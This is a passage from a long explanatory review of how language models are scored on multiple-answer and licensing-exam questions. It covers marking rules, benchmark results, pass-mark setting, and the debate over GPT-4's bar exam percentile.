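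If so, selecting all five options on every question would score 0.52. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, scored lower, at a reported 0.46, although the paper's random baseline makes that look much better than guessing. The two datasets' scores may therefore use the same measure, but a reader can only find this out by redoing the arithmetic. A paper can avoid this problem by printing the formula and one worked example.

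### What testing research has found

Exam researchers have devised many marking rules and have compared them for decades. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* applies a long list of rules to the same students' answers. The data include 1,931 answers to 48 questions in which students had to pick several correct options out of five to seven. Each question was worth up to one point. The average score on these questions ranged from 0.5 to 0.98, depending on the rule. On questions that asked students to mark each of several statements as true or false, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.96.

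The students' knowledge was the same each time. A pass mark of 60% would mean almost nothing on an exam like this unless the examiners had chosen that mark with a particular marking rule in mind.

The score on a single question can differ widely depending on whether wrong selections are penalized. In *INPRESS*, a survey of what clinicians know about invasive pressure monitoring, 303 people answered questions that included several with more than one correct option. On one of these, the average score was 0.82 when the researchers counted only the correct options selected, but 0.16 when they also deducted for wrong ones. Most respondents had evidently selected wrong options along with correct ones.

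Partial credit can make a test more reliable, which means that a candidate's result would change less if they took another version of it. This is because partial credit distinguishes several levels of performance on each question, while all-or-nothing marking distinguishes only two. Dickison's reasons for the change to the NCLEX include greater precision and less benefit from random guessing.

The second of these benefits depends on the rule. Any partial credit gives a blind guesser more points than all-or-nothing marking does, as the table of guessing scores shows, but a deduction stops candidates from collecting points simply by selecting more options.

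Deductions for wrong answers are unpopular in some places, though. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, found that some schools marked multi-answer questions as all or nothing, while others gave half a point or a fraction for each correct choice. None used negative points. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of the research on single-answer questions, recommends marking them simply as right or wrong. It argues against discouraging candidates from answering and notes that penalties may be illegal in some countries, such as Germany.

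These objections apply most strongly to a rule that lets a bad answer to one question take away marks earned on others. Plus/minus marking on the NCLEX can't do that, because no question can score below zero.

### Thirty-one models under other marking schemes

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) examines whether alternative marking changes how language models compare. The study covers 31 models and draws 1,000 questions from each of three general benchmarks: ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every question has one correct answer, so the results aren't direct evidence about questions with several correct answers.

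The researchers compared ordinary accuracy with six schemes from education:

| Scheme | What the model does | Score with *n* options |
|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | Picks one option or abstains | 1 if right, −1/(*n* − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining |
| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Share of wrong options eliminated, or 0 if it eliminates the right one |
| Elimination with penalty | The same | 1/(*n* − 1) for each wrong option eliminated, −1 for the right one |
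| Confidence marking | Picks one option and states low, medium or high confidence | 1, 2 or 3 if right; 0, −2 or −6 if wrong |
| Probability allocation | Gives a probability for each option | Depends on how close the probabilities are to the truth |
| Answer until correct | Tries again after each mistake | Falls with each extra attempt |

Negative marking gives a blind guess an average score of zero. With four options, a guess gains a point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise. Confidence marking rewards a model whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right. The average score is highest when the model selects medium confidence for a chance between 67% and 80%, and high confidence above 80%.

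Negative marking and confidence marking ranked the models much as ordinary accuracy did. Probability allocation, answer until correct, and the two elimination schemes changed the ranking more, and by more than rewording the ordinary prompt did. The study also compared the rankings with those of LLM Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies. Answer until correct often gave the closest match, possibly because users like models that respond well to correction.

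Elimination is the scheme most similar to a multi-answer item, because the model has to decide about several options separately. In the bee-sting question, a model that rules out the antibiotic and the inhaled steroid but keeps the antihistamine would score two thirds. Some models eliminated the option they had chosen under ordinary marking. Smaller models and those without reasoning were generally more likely to contradict themselves. This suggests that a model's decisions about individual options can depend on how a researcher asks for them, and that we can't reliably infer them from the one letter it picks.

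Each scheme had its own instructions and its own formula, and either may have changed the rankings. A model might do badly at elimination because it lacks partial knowledge or because it is not used to listing wrong answers. Bazoge computed both of MediQAl's scores from the same replies, so they don't have this ambiguity.

Re-marking a model's old replies can be unfair if the new rule deducts points for wrong choices. Nursing candidates can find out before the exam that wrong choices lose points, so they can leave out options they are unsure about. A model that has not been told this may select every option that seems plausible. Researchers who plan to deduct points should explain the deduction in the prompt and run the test again.

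### Choosing a rule

To estimate a model's mark on a particular exam, researchers should use that exam's scoring rule, including any essential or unacceptable options and the weight of each question. They should also give the model the same instructions as candidates. On the new US bar exam, exact-match scoring would underestimate the mark of any model that often finds only one of the two correct options.

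Exact match is a good main score for general comparisons of models because guessing scores so low, but it needs a second score that gives credit for partly correct answers. The Jaccard score is the most convenient second score because other researchers already report it, but it should be reported with the scores for random guessing and for selecting every option. Plus/minus marking is probably better for a new benchmark because it is simple to explain and gives much less credit for selecting every option.

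F1 provides little information beyond the Jaccard score on individual items and makes weak answers look better. Per-option agreement is useful when each option is a separate claim that a user might rely on, as in a list of drug interactions, but it is a poor choice for comparing datasets with different numbers of options.

A developer who wants to improve a model needs more detail than any of these scores provides. It would help most to count the correct options the model left out and the wrong ones it added. On the question with key A, C and D, the answers "A, C" and "A, C, D, E" get the same mark under every exam rule in the table, but the first model selected too few options and the second too many. If a medical or legal tool will act on the answers, the developer should also have experts mark the unacceptable options, because an average can hide a small number of dangerous choices.

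## Why models lose marks on multi-answer questions

Counting the options a model left out or wrongly added shows where it lost marks, but not why. Suppose a model is recorded as answering only A in the cyclist's case. It may not know that employers are generally liable for their drivers. It may have recognised both claims as valid but named only the stronger one. Or it may have written "A and B" and the program recorded only the A. Exact match gives zero for all three errors, but more legal training would help only with the first.

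Exact match also hides partial knowledge when the program records everything correctly. A few checks help to separate these causes:

| Check | The model doesn't know | It chooses the wrong number | The marking hides what it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| State how many options are correct | Helps little | Helps a lot | Helps little |
| Ask about the same point in a single-answer question | Often wrong | Usually right | Usually right |
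| Compare the chosen options with the key | Little better than random picks | Mostly right, but too few or too many | Nearly right, or different from what the model wrote |

The results won't always be clear, because knowledge is a matter of degree. For example, a model might assign a probability of 100% to the driver being a correct answer but only 50% to the shop. If it leaves out the shop, we could call that a gap in its knowledge or too much caution.

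### Choosing too few options

The best evidence on how many options models choose comes from *SATA-BENCH*, a 2025 test of 27 models on 1,604 questions. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score, 41.8%. Although Xu and colleagues told the models that every question had at least two correct options, 25 of the 27 chose too few on average. Llama 3.1 70B chose 1.1 too few per question. Nearly 90% of the options it chose were correct, but it got only 18% of the questions completely right.

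The 20 larger models clearly recognised many of the correct options, as all of them had a precision above 80%. In the five fields with a fixed number of options, random picks would have an average precision of only 32% to 44%, because that is the share of options that are correct.

None of the 27 models got the number of correct options right on as many as half of the questions. The best, Claude 3 Sonnet, did so on 48%. A small average error can hide this problem. GPT-4.1 was 0.04 options short on average because its overcounts and undercounts almost cancelled out, but it got the number right on just 45.5% of questions.

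When o3 named the right number of options, it had the right ones about 91% of the time, compared with 53% for the non-expert humans in the study. But a model that identifies exactly the correct options also names the right number, so the questions where o3 did so are partly the ones it was best at. The 91% figure is therefore not enough to conclude that o3's main problem was counting.

*SATA-BENCH* also makes the number of correct answers unusually hard to get right, because its legal and biomedical questions come from text-labelling datasets, not licensing exams. Each legal question presents a piece of EU legislation and asks which topics apply. The correct answers are the labels that the EU's publications office gave the document, and the wrong ones are drawn at random from a list of about 7,000 topics. The biomedical questions use research articles and 15 broad subject headings in much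 the same way.

The number of labels on a document in *SATA-BENCH* depends partly on how thorough the indexer was. On average, the models chose 1.7 too few options in biomedicine and 1.0 too few in law, but only 0.09 too few in news. Part of this difference is probably because the biomedical and legal questions have about twice as many correct options as the news questions. Still, the answer to an exam question, such as whether an employer is liable for a driver, doesn't depend on an indexer's thoroughness, so *SATA-BENCH* may well exaggerate how much trouble models have choosing the right number of options on a real exam.

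### Telling the model how many to choose

Xu and colleagues tried several changes on three of the models. The table shows average exact match.

| Change | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| Add five solved examples | 28.4% |
| Ask the model to consider each option in turn | 30.5% |
| State the average number of correct options in the whole test | 27.3% |
| State the number of correct options in this question | 54.0% |
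| Split the question into several single-answer questions | 45.5% |

Stating the number of correct answers added 21 percentage points. Lucky guessing explains little of this gain. On a question with six options, two of them correct, knowing the number raises the chance of a correct blind guess from 1 in 57 (about 2%) to 1 in 15 (about 7%).

When the prompt did not state how many answers were correct, the models failed 67 of every 100 questions. Stating the number fixed about a third of these failures. In most of the remaining 46, the models must have ranked at least one wrong option above a correct one, which suggests a gap in knowledge or sometimes a doubtful label. Leaving out the number of correct answers therefore looks like an important cause of the low scores, but not the main one.

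For the last row, Xu and colleagues split a question with three correct and six wrong options into three questions, each with one of the correct options and all six wrong ones. A model got credit only if it answered all three correctly. The higher score suggests models can often pick out each correct option when they have to choose only one.

A real specialist exam shows a similar pattern. Takeshita, Kawazu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*, used a Japanese exam for dental radiologists in which every question has five options and the instruction varies:

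| Instruction | Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one | 81 | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Choose two | 41 | 51.2% | 78.0% |
| Choose three | 8 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Choose all correct answers | 19 | 47.4% | 47.4% |

GPT-5 did almost as well on questions that asked for two or three answers as on those that asked for one. When the instruction didn't say how many answers to choose, it did no better than GPT-4. But there were only 19 such questions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 27% to 68%, and they may have covered harder topics. The examining society doesn't publish its answers, so four specialists had to agree on an answer key.

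Candidates are told to select two options on the new US bar exam, but on China's legal exam they must also work out how many are correct. A model that struggles mainly to judge the number of correct options would lose many more marks on the Chinese exam.

### Choice Funnel

Xu and colleagues also developed a method called Choice Funnel, which has a model pick one option at a time:

1. Give the model the question and all the options, and read the probability of each option's letter as the first token of the reply.
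2. Adjust these probabilities for any general preference for particular letters. The researchers estimate this preference beforehand by reordering the options in a tenth of the questions.
3. Record the most probable option and remove it from the list.
4. After the first pick, add "None of the above" to the list and repeat the process.
5. Stop when the model picks "None of the above", or after recording an option with a probability above 90%.

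It may seem odd to stop because the model is confident. The reason is that correct options share the probability while several of them are left, and the last one gets most of it. In the cyclist's case, the driver might start with 55% and the shop with 40%. Once the driver is off the list, the shop might rise to 93%, so the program records it and stops. If the shop reached only 80%, the program would record it and run another round with the friend, the van's maker and "None of the above". (One passage in the paper describes the 90% rule the other way round, but the formal algorithm and the explanation both fit this version.)

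Xu and colleagues tested Choice Funnel on seven small open models. For the five that were not reasoning models, average exact match was 9.8% when a program selected every option above a fixed probability, 18.9% when the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, and 23.5% with Choice Funnel. They report average relative gains of 277% and 30% over the other two methods, but the absolute gain over yes-or-no questions was less than five percentage points. Choice Funnel also needed 64% fewer runs of the model.

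On Microsoft's Phi-3 7B, Choice Funnel's score depended heavily on the rule of stopping at "None of the above". The method scored 29.3% with both stopping rules, 29.2% without the 90% rule, and 3.8% with only the 90% rule.

The models did not change, so these gains are good evidence that the other methods missed some correct answers the models could give. They don't show that Choice Funnel would help the strongest models. The method needs access to token probabilities and makes the model choose before writing any reasoning. Even Phi-3 selected the right number of options only 38% of the time.

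### Licensing questions with nearly correct answers

In *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) tested 29 open models, each with at most 15 billion parameters, on questions from past papers and practice tests for China's licensing exams in traditional medicine. The 2,386 multi-answer questions each have five options, of which an average of 3.5 are correct.

| Model | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Precision | Recall | Options named |
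|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.5% | 55.0% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 3.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.1% | 44.3% | 85.3% | 93.2% | 3.84 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 53.8% | 4.9% | 81.3% | 42.2% | 1.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.0% | 18.1% | 76.3% | 83.4% | 3.82 |

Qwen3.5-2B clearly selected too few options. Gemma 3 12B selected slightly too many, but its main problem was probably poor knowledge of the material. Its precision was 76%, not much better than the 70% that random picks would get, and its single-answer score was also low.

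Huang and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest model, chose slightly wrong sets of options rather than sets of the wrong size. The averages are consistent with this but don't prove it, because overcounts and undercounts could have cancelled out, as they did for GPT-4.1. Still, the model's failures were close to correct. Its average F1 was 90.1% overall and about 78% on the questions it failed. For comparison, on a question with four correct options, leaving one out gives an F1 of 86%, and swapping one for a wrong option gives 75%.

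### Rewritten Polish exam questions

In the *SATA-BENCH* and *TCMQA* comparisons, the single-answer and multi-answer scores mostly come from different questions or different tasks. Lasik and colleagues, whose prompts for Polish medical exams we discussed earlier, instead rewrote the same questions in a harder format. They could convert 26,077 of their 38,431 questions either to this format or to an open-ended one.

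Some of the original questions list numbered statements and offer five combinations of them as answers. In a question about the side effects of chemotherapy, the combinations are "1 and 2", "all of the above", "1 and 3", "2 only" and "3 only", and the correct answer is "1 and 2". The rewritten version drops the combinations and asks for the numbers of the true statements. Other original questions contain options such as "answers C and D are correct". Lasik and colleagues removed these and asked the model to select every correct option. In a third group of questions, they replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct".

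Qwen3.5-122B, the best of the 21 models, scored 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the three kinds of rewritten questions combined. The next table separates the three kinds and adds Llama 3.3 70B for comparison. Its rows are simple averages over the seven sets of exams, so they don't combine exactly to the overall figures.

| Rewriting | Qwen3.5-122B, before | After | Llama 3.3 70B, before | After |
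|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the set of true statements | 73.5% | 48.5% | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Select all correct options | 76.2% | 48.2% | 66.9% | 51.2% |
| Correct option replaced by "none" | 79.8% | 46.0% | 69.4% | 10.0% |

Llama did slightly better than Qwen on questions that required selecting all correct options, but its overall result was much worse because of the "none" questions, which have a single correct answer. A combined score for all the rewritten questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles multi-answer questions.

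### How much of the fall comes from guessing

A lucky guess is less likely on the rewritten multi-answer questions. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If its score is *s* and the chance level is *c*, the share of answers it knows is

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If Qwen guessed blindly among the five options whenever it didn't know the answer, its 73.5% on the statement questions would mean that it knew 66.9% of the answers and guessed another 6.6% correctly. Even if the new format had ruled out lucky guesses, its score should have fallen only to 66.9%, but it fell to 48.5%. Losing lucky guesses therefore explains at most about a quarter of the 25-point drop. On the questions that asked for all correct options, it explains at most 6 of the 28 points lost.

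But exam candidates rarely guess blindly. A candidate who knows only that statement 3 in the chemotherapy question is false can rule out three of the five combinations. Both remaining combinations include statement 2, so the candidate needs to judge only statement 1. In the rewritten question, the candidate has to judge both statements. The original format therefore reveals part of the answer, which probably explains more of the drop than blind guessing does.

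Lasik and colleagues report only exact-match scores for multi-answer questions, so we can't tell how often a model chose the wrong number of statements. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which is a particular handicap when they must judge several statements at once.

Some of the lower scores seem to come from problems with recording the answers. On the statement questions from Poland's final medical exam, Gemma 3 12B scored 2.6% in Polish and 41.3% in English. In the original format, it scored 57.7% in Polish and 63.0% in English, so its Polish was evidently good enough to understand the questions. It may have run the statement numbers together, as some models did.

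### "None of the answers is correct"

Replacing the correct option with "none" leaves the chance level at 20%, so luck can't explain these falls in accuracy. Llama's 10% is half what blind guessing would give, which suggests that it avoided "none" even when the other four options were wrong. Multi-answer items pose a similar difficulty because the model has to decide whether each option is good enough, not just which is best.

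MediPhi, a small medical model from Microsoft, had the opposite tendency. On the Polish-language exams, its average rose from 34% to 60% after the change, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to a bias towards "none". On the English versions, its score fell to about 18%. The test rewards such a bias because "none" is the right answer to every question in this group, so a program that always chose it would score 100%. Mixing in questions where "none" is wrong would solve the problem.

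### Open-ended questions

Lasik and colleagues made another group of questions open-ended by removing the options. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on these, and no other model exceeded 53%. The paper doesn't include scores for the same questions with options, so we can't calculate how much removing the options lowered scores.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on three medical benchmarks with and without the answer options. When they withheld the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Losing lucky guesses could not account for the whole drop, because a model that scores 82.3% with four options would still score about 76% without those guesses.

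Open answers create a new marking problem, however. In the Polish study, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the answers. Of 743 answers that medical experts also marked, the model accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220. The experts were stricter about mistakes in extra information, but more willing to accept an answer based on a different reasonable reading of the question. A model can therefore also score low on open-ended questions despite knowing the material, for example when a question makes full sense only with its options.

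### Did the models remember the answers?

If a model had memorised that the answer to a question was D, rewriting the question would make that memory useless. In one of several tests for such contamination, Lasik and colleagues asked six models to pick the original wording of exam questions from among reworded versions. Estimated contamination ranged from about 3% to 27%, but it was not clearly lower for the 2026 exams, which the models should not have seen, than for the 2015 and 2020 exams. The test may partly measure how well a model recognises the style of an exam question.

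They also searched the web for questions from 2023. For the final medical exam, which every new doctor takes, they found the same or an equivalent question in 169 of 194 cases, and the correct answer in 36. For the specialist exams, they found no page with both a question and its correct answer. If memorised answers had caused much of the drop, Qwen3.5-122B should have lost more on the final exam than on the specialist exams, but it lost 31 points on the final exam and 32 on the specialist exams. Memorisation may have raised some of the original scores, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

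### Has the gap narrowed?

*SATA-BENCH* tested models from 2025 and earlier, and the Polish study included no flagship commercial models. More recent results are much better. Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice part of Japan's 2026 bar exam. For the 2024 exam, Shin reports 173 for Opus and about 95 for a copy of GPT-4.1 trained for an earlier study.

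Opus's 171 points include partial credit, but if every wrong answer costs at least one point, it still got at least 73 of the 77 questions completely right. Some of the questions require the model to judge each statement true or false without being told how many are true. But Shin gave the open models relevant statutes and case summaries, and probably gave them to Opus too. These materials raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, the model on which Shin built XLaw-JP-27B, by at least 17 points.

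Smaller models still struggle when an answer combines several judgements. XLaw-JP-27B earned 86% of the points on questions that require choosing the correct pair of statements, but only 33% on those that require choosing a row of true-or-false judgements from a table. Qwen3-Swallow 32B was better than XLaw-JP-27B at judging single statements, yet it scored 82 on the 2026 exam, against an average of 116 for single runs of XLaw-JP-27B. Qwen3-Swallow reasoned at such length that it often ran out of tokens, and 12% of its exam replies contained no readable answer, so its score on those questions did not measure its knowledge.

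*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on Japan's medical licensing exam, and each answered between 95% and 98% of the questions correctly. The paper doesn't give a separate score for multi-answer questions, which state how many options to choose. One common mistake was choosing more than one option on single-answer questions, whereas most models on *SATA-BENCH* chose too few options.

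Outside law and medicine, *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found a fairly small gap on questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. The models it tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, averaged 94% on single-answer questions and 88% on multi-answer ones. There were only 32 questions of each kind, so the six-point gap amounts to about two questions.

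The gap has clearly narrowed for the strongest models, at least when the exam states the number of correct options or asks for a judgement on every statement. The evidence is weaker for questions that only say "select all that apply". GPT-5's score of 9 out of 19 in dental radiology dates from September 2025, and none of these studies tests a late-2026 model on legal or medical licensing questions of that kind. China's legal exam would be a good source of such questions.

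## Passing marks, percentiles and current scores

A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly may pass one licensing exam and fail another. Boards usually decide how much a new doctor or lawyer needs to know, then work out which score on a particular version of the exam corresponds to that, rather than starting from a percentage.

### Setting the standard

In one common procedure, the Angoff method, experts estimate what percentage of barely competent candidates would answer each exam question correctly. They might say 90% for the bee-sting question and 40% for one on a rare drug reaction. The sum of these estimates is the score they expect from a barely competent candidate, and the board can use it as a first proposal for the pass mark.

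Boards also consider other evidence when they set pass marks. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) describes a review of the pass mark for the second of the three US medical licensing exams. The committee considered recommendations from panels of doctors and educators, surveys of examinees, residency program directors and other groups, trends in results, and score precision. It then raised the pass mark from 214 to 218 on a three-digit scale.

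A pass mark is partly a policy choice. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* lists the 2025 pass marks for the older US bar exam, which range from 260 to 270 out of 400. A score of 265 is a pass in Minnesota but a fail in Texas. In July 2025, 7.7% of candidates, or about 2,600 people, scored between 260 and 269.

### Scaling and equating

Versions of an exam differ in difficulty, so boards adjust scores to compensate, a process called equating. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability* explains that a score should represent the same level of performance whichever version a candidate takes. One common method is to repeat some old questions in a new version. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder, and the board gives a higher score for the same number of correct answers.

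Unlike grading on a curve, equating does not make a candidate's score depend on how well others at the same sitting do. It does make the percentage of correct answers needed to pass vary. According to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*, this percentage is typically about 60%, but it differs between the three Steps and between versions of each.

Boards then report the result on their own scale. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, estimate that about 60% correct on the MBE, the multiple-choice part of the older bar exam, may give a scaled score of 133 out of 200. A scaled score of 133 therefore doesn't mean that 66.5% of the answers were correct. The pass mark in New York is 266, so a candidate who scored 133 on both the MBE and the written part would just pass there.

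The new bar exam is even harder to imitate. Most jurisdictions have set their pass marks between 610 and 620 on the exam's scale of 500 to 750. NCBE gives no separate result for multiple choice, so a researcher who has tested a model only on multiple-choice questions can't say whether it would pass.

### Weights for written work

On the older exam, the MBE counts for 50% of the score, the essays for 30% and the performance tests for 20%. Each state grades its own candidates' written work. The marks are then scaled to have roughly the same average and spread as the multiple-choice MBE scores, so that candidates aren't at a disadvantage if their state has strict graders.

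The bar exam generally has no minimum score for each part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. A model with 160 points on the MBE needs only 110 on the written work to reach 270, but a researcher who skips the written work tests only half the exam.

### How much one paper can tell

Even a correctly converted score depends on which questions happened to be in the paper. If a model would answer a share *p* of all such questions correctly, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of

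√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error for a score of 80% on 200 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%. If the pass mark is near 60%, this uncertainty hardly matters for a model that scored 80%, but a model that scored 63% could easily fail another exam paper.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 84% on the same 200 questions. If the scores are treated as independent, the four-point difference has a standard error of 3.8 points, so it could well be due to chance. But models often fail the same questions. If the better model got 12 questions right that the other missed, and missed 4 that the other got right, the standard error falls to about 2 points, which makes the lead borderline statistically significant. Readers can only make this calculation if researchers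 publish each model's result on every question.

Human scores have the same problem. USMLE puts the standard error of measurement for Step 2 at about 5 points on the exam's own scale, more than its 4-point increase in the pass mark.

### GPT-3.5 and the multiple-choice section

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz began the best-known attempt to turn a model's answers into an exam result. They bought an official MBE practice exam and gave it to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. They ran the exam 107 times, using seven kinds of prompt and different settings for temperature and reply length. Some prompts asked for a single letter, and others asked for an explanation or a ranking.

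The model did best when the prompt asked for its first, second and third choices. With the best settings, its first choice was correct on 50.3% of the questions, twice the 25% expected from guessing but well below the human candidates' average of 68%. The correct answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time, compared with 50% and 75% from guessing. It reached the average passing rate in two of the seven subjects, evidence and torts. Further training on 200 practice questions made the model worse.

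The 50.3% slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Bommarito and Katz chose the best combination of prompt and settings after seeing the results on the same exam. A later paper that both co-wrote gives 42% to 46% as the fairer figure to compare with an average over all prompts and settings. The same model averaged 45.1% on a newer practice exam.

Bommarito and Katz predicted that a model would pass the multiple-choice section within 18 months. It took about three.

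### GPT-4 and the whole exam

That later paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), first appeared as a draft in March 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4. The researchers tested the model on all three parts of the exam. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT, and beat the average human candidate in five of seven subjects.

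For the written parts, they used the essay questions and performance tests from July 2022. Human candidates get all the parts of a question at once, but they gave the model each sub-question separately, in lightly edited wording, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on the marks.

| Part | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Maximum |
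|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MBE) | 157 | 116 | 200 |
| Essays | 84 | 60 | 120 |
| Performance tests | 56 | 37 | 80 |
| Total | 297 | 213 | 400 |

A score of 297 would pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. OpenAI gave the total as 298 and said GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers. The percentile claim became the most widely repeated part of the result.

### Which candidates did GPT-4 beat?

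The claim about the top 10% had little support. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2023) found no source for it in OpenAI's technical report. In their draft, Katz and colleagues mentioned a percentile approaching the 90th only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from a recent exam. Illinois had published such charts, and in the one for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

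Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are a weaker group. Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups: July candidates, first-time takers and those who passed. For July candidates, he used another Illinois chart. No official distribution existed for first-time takers, so he assumed a bell curve, taking the average from NCBE's figures and working out the spread from New York's pass rate. He then removed everyone below 270 to estimate how GPT-4 compared with those who passed.

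| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

These percentiles are all approximate, and Martínez's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the overall comparison with those who passed. Compared with that group, GPT-4 scored well above average on the multiple-choice section but near the bottom on the written section.

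NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner, now publishes national score distributions, so we can check the estimates without the Illinois charts or the bell curve. If scores are spread evenly within each ten-point band of its 2025 figures, a score of 297 is higher than about 89% of February scores but only 59% of July scores. Among July scores of at least 270, it is higher than about 41%. The July average was four points lower in 2022 than in 2025, so GPT-4 would have ranked slightly higher among the July 2022 candidates, who answered the same essay questions, but Martínez's main point clearly holds.

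Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that they stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason justifies using February results, and the July chart that Martínez used also dates from before the pandemic. Katz and Bommarito promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version, which focuses on the score.

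A percentile was probably not worth arguing about, because licensing exams test for minimum competence and few candidates have any reason to aim far above the pass mark. NCBE warns users of the new exam not to compare percentiles from different sittings, since each is relative only to the people who took that sitting.

### How the essays were marked

Martínez also questioned the essay marks. Official graders work from a detailed guide to each question, but Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, and the scores of those answers are unknown. Official graders also receive training, and they first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they agree. The two researchers who marked GPT-4's essays reported no such training, and they knew they were marking a model.

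Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official process. They say they marked conservatively, and that colleagues who assessed selected answers gave equal or higher marks. They have published all the answers so others can mark them again.

Katz and colleagues also seem to have converted GPT-4's written marks to points in simple proportion, whereas the official procedure scales them to the MBE. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests, which is 70%, and its 84 and 56 points are also exactly 70% of the maximum. The shortcut has some basis, since a mark of 4 generally counts as a pass and converts to about 133 points out of 200, half the New York pass mark. But the result could easily be several points out, which matters for a percentile. Martínez estimates that losing nine points would move GPT-4's written work from the 48th percentile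 of July candidates to the 31st.

The pass itself is much less doubtful. GPT-4 scored 157 points on the MBE, so it needed 113 on its written work to reach a total of 270. If marks convert to points proportionally, that requires an average mark of 3.4 out of 6. Martínez accepts that the marks would have to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed.

He also repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same score, 75.6% over 50 runs, with a 95% interval from 74.7% to 76.4%. The interval is as narrow as 10,000 independent answers would give, but there were only 200 questions, each asked 50 times. It therefore measures how much the score would vary if GPT-4 took the same test again. On a test with different questions, the margin would be closer to six points either way.

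The prompt also affected the score. With little more than the instruction "Please answer the following question", GPT-4 scored 70.9%. With detailed instructions and several solved examples, which made the test no longer zero-shot, it scored 79.5%. Martínez converts these to about 150 and 164 points, the 70th and 95th percentiles of July candidates. Many people score close to the middle, so a modest change in the number of correct answers can move a model past a quarter of all candidates.

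### Official pass rules in Japan

Some exams require more than a minimum total score to pass. *KokushiMD-10* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied official pass rules to the Japanese exams for ten health professions, including medicine, dentistry, nursing and pharmacy. It covered 50 exams from 2020 to 2024, with more than 11,500 questions in total.

To pass the medical exam, a candidate has to answer at least 80% of a set of essential questions correctly and also reach the overall thresholds. Benchmark accuracy can therefore rank a model that fails above one that passes. On an exam with 100 essential questions and 300 others, a model that gets 79 of the essential questions and 285 of the others right has an accuracy of 91% but fails, while one that gets 80 and 220 right has an accuracy of 75% and may pass.

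The medical exam also has prohibited options, choices that could seriously harm a patient. Liu and colleagues say that selecting one means automatic failure. They don't explain how they identified these options or report how often models chose them, so it is unclear whether their count of medical exam passes takes this rule into account. Anyone applying the rule would need its exact wording from Japan's health ministry, including whether a single such choice is enough to fail.

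When Liu and colleagues gave 33 models only the text of the questions, 12 passed at least one of the 50 exams. In a separate test that included the pictures, 6 of 11 models passed at least one. GPT-4o passed about 70% of the exams and had the highest average score in five professions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest in the other five. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

Failing scores are less informative than passing ones, because some models probably didn't follow the output format the prompt demanded. Six models got no answers right, which is practically impossible on thousands of multiple-choice questions unless the scoring program can't parse the replies. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 11 points on the medical exam, while Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, averaged 142. More models may therefore have the knowledge to pass an exam than the 12 that did.

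Pictures made surprisingly little difference on the medical exam. GPT-4o averaged 433 points without them and 437 with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 414 to 390 when they were included. About a fifth of the questions had a picture, but the models could apparently often answer from the text or could not make much use of the image.

### Weighting questions by what they reveal

Accuracy also treats every question as equally informative. Item-aware scoring estimates the properties of each question together with the ability of each model. Luo and colleagues, whose one-letter prompt we described earlier, used this formula:

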